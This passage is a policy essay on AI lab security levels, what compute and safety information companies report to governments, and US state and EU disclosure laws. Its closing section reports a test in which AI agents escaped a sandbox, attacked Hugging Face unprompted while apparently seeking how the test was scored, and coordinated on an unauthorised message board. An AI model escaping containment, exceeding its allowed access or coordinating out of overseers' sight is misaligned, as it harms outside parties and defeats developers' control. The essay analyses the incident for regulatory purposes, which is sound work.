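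Published estimates of companies' security are informed guesses, and they vary in what they measure. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for protecting weights and thought Google might be at SL3. He rated the protection of secrets as much worse and suggested that a fairly amateur attempt to steal them might succeed. By spring 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at roughly SL3, without assessing each company separately. This is consistent with Dean's prediction that they would start to restrict fast connections out of their data centres in 2026.

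The companies' policies mostly describe what they intend to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and lists the security of weights as a component their policies share. The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* raises its security standard for misuse risks to what a blog analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes as "Security Level 2+". This means SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, so the new standard seems to lie between SL2 and SL3.

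Few companies want to go much further alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry because it fears falling behind competitors that don't follow it. Anthropic has not lowered its existing protections. The blog post on safeguards argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-minded company shouldn't pay for it on its own. *Closing the AI Security Gap* disagrees in part, and recommends that companies protect their riskiest internal models to at least about SL4, with technical and financial help from the US government.

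If these estimates are right, a determined state could probably steal a leading company's weights without seeing any government reports. A leaked report could still make the theft easier or help the state decide when to attempt it, and it could help weaker attackers more.

### Splitting what a company says about its security

Belfield proposes telling the public only that a company's security is "sufficient" and telling the government its RAND security level. But he notes that companies have occasionally published their level, and thinks they could continue to do so if this doesn't increase risk.

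Publishing the security level seems better in most cases than saying only that security is "sufficient". If a company announces that it meets SL3, a criminal gang learns that an attack will probably fail, and a state learns that one of its standard operations might work, but neither learns how to get in. A capable state could probably find out the level by probing the company, and outsiders already publish their own estimates. Customers and legislators gain more, because they can compare SL3 with what the company's models can do. They learn little from the word "sufficient", especially when the company decides what it means.

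Disclosure is more difficult when a company has fallen short of its security commitments. Suppose it promised SL3 for a model that is good at hacking, then discovers that its defences only reach SL2. Announcing this publicly right away would encourage criminals to attack before the company fixed the problem. The company should tell the government at once, so that officials can help or order it to restrict the model, and tell the public after the repair. A deadline for the public statement would stop the company from hiding the problem indefinitely.

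A limit on outgoing data doesn't have to stay secret, because it still works when attackers know about it. Other defences depend on surprise, such as the false information that a company can plant to trace a leak, which RAND includes among its measures for SL4. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's similar contrast between an army, which gains nothing from publishing a map of its landmines, and programmers, who can benefit from publishing their code because outsiders help to find its flaws.

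Anthropic already sorts its information in roughly this way. It redacts the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals. Anthropic says the redactions protect intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. The full version goes to the board, all full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company. That is a large group, given that SL3 is partly about defending against insiders.

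Anthropic's first public Risk Report, from February 2026, also has a section on "notable security controls". *Closing the AI Security Gap* uses the report to show that one control, which lets only approved programs run, meets an SL4 requirement. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data fall somewhat short of SL4 because it enforces them in the network rather than in hardware. An outsider could therefore check part of Anthropic's security without seeing a list of its weaknesses.

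For the rest, the public has to take the company's word or rely on an auditor. An auditor with access to everything could confirm a published level and keep the reasons private. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company more than a B- for its safety framework, and complained that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. They noted that Anthropic has committed to third-party audits, which would make its public statements much easier to believe.

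### Thefts, leaks and copying

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes four incidents at leading AI companies. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. This may have been the most valuable information lost in the four incidents, since employees discuss unpublished methods in their messages. Nothing in the essay suggests that a report to a regulator or a public announcement helped the hacker.

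Anthropic caused two of the others itself. In March 2026, its wrongly configured publishing system leaked early news about Mythos Preview. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The Mythos Preview leak was an unplanned disclosure of capabilities, and no government had any part in it. The source code may have shown competitors how Anthropic builds a product around its models, but it did not include model weights.

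Anthropic's most serious lapse came in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the same day that the company launched the model for a limited set of users. Publicity may have contributed, because outsiders could learn from the announcement and the earlier leak that the model was worth reaching. But the group got in because Anthropic had shared access with another organisation, and giving a regulator or outside evaluator access could create the same kind of opening. The essay does not describe the group as copying the model's weights, so the breach does not by itself disprove the estimate that Anthropic's weights have SL3 protection.

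None of the four incidents began with a company's report to a regulator. This is only weak evidence that such reports are safe, because in 2023 governments held very little of this information for anyone to steal. Governments' record of protecting other company secrets is a better guide.

Competitors can also learn from a model through ordinary access to it. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that distillation from reasoning models helped the Chinese company DeepSeek to rival leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget. However, DeepSeek's reported budget of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

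The RAND report does not accuse DeepSeek of copying an American company's model. A developer that wanted to copy one could start with a customer account and try them all, so it would not need a government report to find out which to copy. Once a company sells access to a model, confidentiality rules for regulators can't protect what competitors can learn by using it.

### When publication helps defenders more

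Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the people trying to prevent harm already know about the danger, whether publication will lead more of them to work on it, whether a good defence exists, and whether they can spread it cheaply.

Defenders can often act on information about software flaws. A programmer can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the whole system. Nuclear engineering information is even less useful to defenders, because the design of a centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

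Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing AI research often helps defenders less than disclosing software flaws does. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, which a software update can't change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

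This conclusion applies only partly to capability results. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, code and weights, which readers can use to build something. A general result, such as the news that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws, gives attackers no method. It should usually help defenders more than attackers, if the defenders have time to respond and didn't already know about it.

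However, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a working attack on it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A fix that takes two weeks is now very late. Companies therefore have more reason than in 2020 to keep specific unfixed flaws private and to warn defenders in general terms before a model exists. The case for early warning is even stronger in biology, where a Mythos-like jump is plausible within six to twelve months, according to the essay. New vaccines and detection systems take longer to produce than software updates, so a test result on a finished model might arrive too late to help much, whereas a forecast could give defenders extra months.

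Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out a risk that METR raised, which is that thieves are more likely to target a model once they know it exists. The same announcement is much riskier from a company at SL2 than from one at SL4. A company with weak security should therefore tell its government and improve its defences before it publicly announces what the model can do.

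## What does reporting computing power reveal, and can it be kept secret?

A company can choose when to announce what a model can do, but it has to plan the training in advance, because training takes a great many chips, a lot of electricity and usually weeks or months. A government that wants early warning can therefore ask about training compute before there is a model to test.

### Why regulators count operations

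A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, whereas capability evaluations need at least a partly trained model. If the company has set aside a cluster for 90 days, for example, it can estimate the total with simple arithmetic. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so regulators set a threshold in FLOP and look more closely at any model above it.

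The computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) listed several reasons in a comment to the US Department of Commerce. Developers can improve a model in one field, such as biology, with a little extra training that barely changes the total computing power used. They can give it better prompts or outside tools. They can also let it use more computing power when it answers, as OpenAI did with o1. A figure for the original training run doesn't reflect any of these improvements.

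Better algorithms cause a slower problem. MIRI, like RAND, puts the halving time for compute at about eight months. Suppose this held for the three years after October 2023, when a US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. By October 2026, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2023 with:

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the threshold, so the developer would not have to report the run. MIRI recommends revising the threshold regularly, and still considers compute the best measure available. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, instead recommends starting from capabilities, as draft guidelines from the US government's AI Safety Institute did in July 2024.

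ITIF is right that officials ultimately care about capability. But a rule that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities can't require a company to report before it has trained and tested one. Compute is more useful for deciding when officials should ask questions than for measuring danger, and those questions can be about capabilities.

Reporting computing power requires rules for counting operations. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which one engineer might count as one operation and another as two. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the second method is 6 × 10²⁵ by the first, and would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. The American proposal counted each multiplication and addition as two operations. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that the proposal still left the meaning of "training run"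 unclear.

### What a rival could work out

Take the earlier example of 100,000 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, but for 90 days instead of 100. Chips fall short of their top speed because they spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another. The run uses:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about three times the threshold in the 2023 order. The run would cross the threshold after 29 days.

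A competitor who saw all these figures could estimate the cost of the run. It takes 216 million chip-hours, so at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $430 million. The estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and earlier experiments, and can be far below what the company spent, as with DeepSeek's reported budget. But the competitor would still learn roughly how much money it needs to keep up.

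The competitor would also learn roughly when the model will be released. A run that starts on 1 January finishes at the end of March, and testing and further training follow. Companies seem to have shortened this last stage since GPT-4, so the competitor could predict the season of the release more reliably than the week. A thief would be more interested in the end of March, when a complete set of weights will exist.

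A competitor could compare the new model's scale, 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with that of its own runs and guess how good the model will be. It would have to assume that the company's methods and data are about as good as its own, which may be quite wrong.

The most sensitive number is probably the 40 percent, the share of the cluster's maximum computing power that the company actually used. Manufacturers publish the top speed of their chips, and a competitor may already know how many the company has. If it also learns the dates and the exact total, it can calculate the percentage by dividing the total by the most the cluster could have done in 90 days, 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then knows how well the company's engineers run a large cluster. A competitor that manages only 30 percent would learn that it could get a third more from the chips it already owns, though not how.

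Rounding helps with this. If the company reports "about 3 × 10²⁶", the true total could be from 2.5 to 3.5 × 10²⁶, and the competitor can infer only that the company achieves between 32 and 45 percent. A regulator loses almost nothing, since every figure in that range is well above the threshold. It could still use the rounded total for the cross-check that Belfield recommends, which can't detect small discrepancies. The regulator would need a more exact figure only for a run close to the threshold.

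### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The reporting requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kolt and colleagues note a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' existence, location and computing power.

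The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to selected companies on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The government said it wanted to know whether American companies could supply models to the defence industry, whether those models were reliable and well protected, and whether enemies might use them to build weapons.

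A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned for the next six months. The same would have applied to anyone acquiring a cluster with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. The 100,000 chips in the example reach exactly 10²⁰, so one more chip would have made the cluster reportable. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded either threshold, and said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold.

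After each quarterly notice, BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover training plans, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, points out that BIS could also ask about other things, and that companies could face civil or criminal penalties for refusing. A thief would have learned little from the notice itself but could have learned a great deal from the answers.

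MIRI noticed a gap in the schedule that would let a company finish a run by the time it had to report it. A company that decided on a new run just after sending its April notice could start on 16 April and finish 90 days later, on 15 July, the day its next notice was due. MIRI proposed that companies report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. This would improve early warning more than making every company report more often. The trade associations wanted reports only once or twice a year, which would have widened the gap unless BIS also adopted MIRI's proposal.

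### Confidential reports by email

The proposal acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and protected it mainly through law. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law BIS relied on for its authority, barred officials from publishing what companies told them unless the President decided that withholding it was contrary to the national defence. That restriction does not protect the information from hackers, and under the Federal Register text, companies were to send their notices to an ordinary email address.

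Commenters who disagreed about much else said this wasn't good enough. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the rule but asked for end-to-end encryption, strict access controls, automatic defences against fraudulent emails, and guidelines on whom BIS could share the reports with. SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members in the information business, opposed the use of email for sensitive material. It warned that sending the password for an encrypted attachment in a separate message adds no safety, because a hacker who gets into the inbox can read both. It wanted an isolated system that limits how much data can leave.

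The isolated system seems more important than encryption. Encryption protects a report on its way to BIS, but someone there has to decrypt it, and a collection of decrypted reports from up to 15 companies would be a much better target than any one email.

SIIA, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted the reports to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for secure handling and more time to respond. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

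The commenters disagreed much more about how much to collect. SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to ask for the minimum, which would reduce both the damage from a leak and their members' paperwork. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, to request more information about safety practices, open a confidential channel for workers and set up a registry of chips. MIRI wanted the most detailed answers. Its suggested questions cover how chips connect to one another, who rents large amounts of compute, who can order an emergency shutdown, and which employees with access to secrets have recently left. They also cover companies' internal forecasts of future AI capabilities, so a version of MIRI's plan would also have made BIS a store of forecasts.

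MIRI proposed that BIS divide this information into three tiers rather than keep it all in one place with the same protection. Algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details would get the strictest protection. Evaluation results could go to selected agencies and trusted partners, and low-risk general information could circulate more widely. MIRI warned that leaks would be a serious liability for data centres, but also that BIS shouldn't use the information's sensitivity as an excuse for weak oversight.

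The tiers are sensible, but they don't justify every question. A list of employees who recently left and know a company's secrets would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits. BIS could ask whether the company has a procedure for departing staff without asking for their names.

### What became of the duty

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that BIS would probably adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration abandoned it. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. AGORA recorded the rule as not finalised in November 2024, and a later listing based on Federal Register data still shows it as a proposal.

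In January 2025, the outgoing administration also used the figure of 10²⁶ in an export control, which required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least that many operations, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The control did not revive the reporting duty. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the control and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

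The federal government does not seem to have replaced the general duty to report training compute in Biden's order. The European Union, however, requires developers to notify it of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to help decide which developers its transparency law covers. The run in the example would cross the European threshold in under three days.

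### Can anyone hide a giant data centre?

Biden's order required cluster owners to report locations, which might help spies and saboteurs. Belfield accepts that naming the cluster used for a particular training run might invite cyberattacks, but he doubts that companies can keep it secret for long. He argues that a 1-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, because it would be larger than a company needs in one place to serve customers. Anyone who finds the cluster would therefore know what it is for. Satellites can photograph gas turbines on the site or its connection to a nearby power plant.

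He claims that outsiders can find the site and that they can tell what happens there. The first claim is strong. The research organisation Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track large AI data centres. Buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment are difficult to hide, and companies usually need permission to build them. Cooling is especially informative because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. An outsider who can estimate how much heat the equipment removes can also estimate the most power the chips could use, and therefore roughly how many chips there are.

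If each chip in the example needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a 1-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them. This is an upper limit, since some of the halls may still be empty. Newer chips also do more work with the same power.

On the same assumption, the 100,000 chips need only 140 megawatts, about a seventh of the power of Belfield's giant cluster. This weakens his argument, because a company could complete a run of three times the American threshold at a site that stands out much less, perhaps among other data centres that do ordinary work. A gigawatt site could finish the same run in about 13 days, or do several such runs at once.

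His claim about use is also doubtful. A company doesn't need a gigawatt in one place to serve its customers, but it can still use a large site for them when no training run needs it. A company with several large sites can also move work between them. The roof looks much the same in an image either way. MIRI wanted cluster owners to report how much of their capacity goes to training, and noted that they would have to find out what their customers were doing. Since even the owner may not know how a cluster is being used, an outsider is unlikely to learn it from a photograph.

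The table shows what outsiders can learn about a large site and what a leaked government report could add. The last column is a judgement.

| Fact about the site | What outsiders can learn | What a leaked report would add |
|---|---|---|
| Location and buildings | Position, size and progress of construction | Very little once construction starts |
| Power and cooling | Approximate maximum power and number of chips | Exact figures and future expansion plans |
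| Current work | Usually little | Which run is there, and when its weights will exist |
| Network layout | Almost nothing | Which connections to attack to stop a run or copy data |
| Guards and access | Fences and gates | Staffing, procedures and the easiest way in |
| Emergency shutdown | Almost nothing | How to cause one, and whom to impersonate |

### Which facts deserve secrecy

Governments gain little by hiding the location and approximate power of a very large site that already exists. A hostile state can buy or take its own photographs, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from neighbours and local officials. Secrecy is more useful for smaller sites, because an official list could reveal which of dozens of similar buildings holds an AI cluster. Plans for new sites also deserve protection until the company applies for permits, since a competitor could otherwise try to get the land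 or electricity first.

Reporting that a training run has crossed a legal threshold reveals little about a company that everyone already expects to train frontier models. A rounded total of the computing power used is also fairly safe to publish after the model's release, when competitors can test the model. Before release, the total and the run's dates help competitors plan, and the dates also help thieves. Regulators should receive both early and keep them confidential until the model is released.

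Some facts about computing power should stay secret for longer. The exact total, combined with the dates and the number of chips, would reveal how efficiently a company uses its cluster, which remains useful to competitors after release. An attacker would gain more from knowing where the weights are, how the network is laid out, and how guards and shutdown procedures work. Most officials need none of these details. An agency that helps protect the site may need them, but it could inspect them there instead of asking the company to email them.

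## What must AI companies already tell governments, and who else can see it?

Since President Trump ended the federal duty to report training compute, the binding rules on what AI companies must tell governments have come mainly from three American states and the European Union. Their four laws all require companies to publish some safety information and send other information privately to officials. The laws differ on whether officials ever see what a company removes before publication.

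### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) from the law firm Wiley. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety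 Law* (2026).

The state laws share most of their definitions. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and impose the heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models throughout the country.

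Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act sets the strictest duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed it.

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than the American ones. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million.

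Two documents matter most in the table below. A *safety framework* describes how a company identifies and manages catastrophic risks. A report on each new model covers the company's risk assessments and their results. US states call this a transparency report, and the EU calls it a model report. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
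|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 | Begins 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Published | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report and summary | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
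| Sent only to an authority | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Notice of a large model; full framework and model report; incident reports; answers to requests |
| When | Summaries every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Summaries every three months, or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | Summaries every three months, or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | Notice within two weeks; framework within five business days of its adoption; model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
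| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same as California | Same as California | From public summaries: whatever would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. From the authority's copy: only what national security law requires |
| Who keeps the unredacted copy | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years; the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | The developer and the EU's AI Office |
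| Can public-records requests reach the private reports? | No, they are exempt | No, they are exempt | No, they are exempt | People can ask, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect security, commercial interests or an investigation |

The American laws also set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must warn whichever authority can respond, such as the police.

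### Who can read the missing parts?

A California official reading a company's published framework sees the same redactions as everyone else. The company decides what to redact, and describes the type of redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows. SB 53 does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the private reports, a right to read the full text. The state's Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

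From 2028, an Illinois law will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor the unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the law. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. This is close to inspection without copying, which suits algorithmic secrets. However, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. The state receives a redacted version of the auditor's report, even if it asks for the report directly.

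New York's government may eventually see more. The state legislature gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write further reporting rules, and named the transmission of company frameworks as a possible subject. The office could try to use this power to request unredacted frameworks or capability forecasts, although companies would probably object. California's agency has no comparable power.

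The EU's AI Office receives the full documents from companies that have signed the Code, so EU officials can read passages about an American company's safeguards that California officials can't. Article 78 of the AI Act requires EU officials to respect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it.

The exemptions from public-records laws are broad, but they have weak points. New York's exemption for internal-use reports cites Section 1421 of the law, but the duty to submit them is in Section 1422. A judge would probably treat this as a drafting error, though a determined requester could challenge it in court. State exemptions also don't bind federal agencies. If California passes an incident report to a federal agency, someone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. To withhold it, the agency would have to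 rely on that act's exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

California and Illinois officials may pass incident reports to their governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but neither state's law lists summaries of risk from internal use among the documents they may share. New York's office may send both kinds of document to other government bodies. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise the narrower rules in California and Illinois. They think the internal-use summaries are among the most likely sources of information about national security, and that this information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They are right that sharing is valuable, but each additional recipient holds another copy that must be protected.

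### Duties that look ahead

Most of these duties concern existing models or past incidents, but a few give officials some idea of what is coming.

The American ones are the summaries of risk from internal use. Under the state laws, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. So a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff use, but it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Companies often sell a version of a model after using it themselves, so officials may learn about the next product early.

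A quarterly summary can easily arrive too late for this. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for only 42 days when the company announced it. If a company starts using a model the day after it sends a summary and announces the model 42 days later, the next summary isn't due until about seven weeks after the announcement. Quarterly summaries work better for models that a company keeps internal for longer.

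The laws don't specify what a summary must contain. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, it has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. The state laws partly prevent this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers risks from internal use. But the company writes the framework, so it can still decide how often and how thoroughly to assess a model.

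The EU gets its earliest warning when a company notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk, which it must do within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP knows long before the end that it will pass the threshold of 10²⁵, so the Commission should hear about the model during training, if not before. California's definition of a frontier developer also includes a company that has started training a model and intends to pass the state's threshold, but the company does not have to tell anyone that it has started.

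The Code goes further and requires something close to a capability forecast. A company that signs it must divide each systemic risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

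Suppose a company's best model can help a skilled hacker but can't carry out a whole attack alone, and the company's next tier begins when a model can. In its framework, the company might estimate a 60 percent chance of reaching that tier by June 2027, assuming it finishes a new computing cluster by the end of 2026. The American laws require companies to publish the thresholds in their frameworks, but not to estimate when a model will cross them.

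The EU's requirement has limits as a source of forecasts. Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' dates may refer to different abilities. The estimates cover only the next step, and a company may go up to a year without reviewing its framework. Under the Code, companies also give the assumptions behind each estimate, which are the part most likely to reveal a training method to a thief. An outline by METR (2025) shows that a framework should describe planned as well as existing measures, so a reader may learn from the same document when a dangerous model is due and which defences the company has yet to build.

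The AI Office should now have timeline estimates from several companies, but they are in separate frameworks, and the Code doesn't require anyone to combine them, compare them or check later whether they were right. The public may see very little of them, because a company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The American federal route

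At the federal level, companies mostly share information voluntarily. The main recipient is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These allowed government staff to test each company's major new models before and after public release. Officials can learn more by testing a model themselves than by reading the company's summary, but no law requires a developer to sign such an agreement.

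The June 2026 executive order on access to models before release is also voluntary for companies. In general, an executive order directs federal agencies, and can impose duties on a private company only if a statute gives the President that power. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their compute. A voluntary scheme avoids a legal dispute over the President's authority, but companies can decline to take part, including those with the most to hide.

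President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The President called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its main measures concern oversight within companies. An auditor may discover that a model is far more capable than the public knows, but that helps the government only if somebody tells it.

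A company can choose not to tell federal officials about a model, but it can't lawfully tell them that a model it knows to be dangerous is harmless. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give a federal agency materially false information, whether or not the agency had a right to ask for it. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

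State law could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. All three states allow a developer to satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as equally strict. In Illinois, the federal rules must also require independent audits. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks state law. If CAISI published suitable guidance on reporting incidents, California could enforce it against developers that chose this route, even though federal law wouldn't require them to follow it. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because its reported contents don't include a standard for reporting incidents.

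### A test case: the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws.

Arnold and Llerena describe how the test went wrong. OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity, and had confined the agents to a "sandbox", a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, escaped through it and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without any person telling them to. Early accounts suggested that they were trying to get the test's answers. METR concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they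 seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

This seems like an event governments would want to know about. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and Arnold and Llerena argue that it may not have required a report.

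SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois define them in the same way:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

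Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach and the financial damage was limited, so it could qualify only as a case of deception. Arnold and Llerena consider each condition for this. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about the test's purpose is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment and not, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, to see whether agents would attack a real company. They think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a breach that did little damage is very different from one that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion.

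Their argument is persuasive on deception and somewhat less so on catastrophic risk. The agents carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could say that the harm was small, but California could answer that the breach made a much larger one easier to foresee. METR's later findings about the unauthorised message board strengthen the case that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, though secret coordination among agents isn't necessarily deception of their developer. A careful company would probably report such an incident to be safe, but the law should make clear whether it has to.

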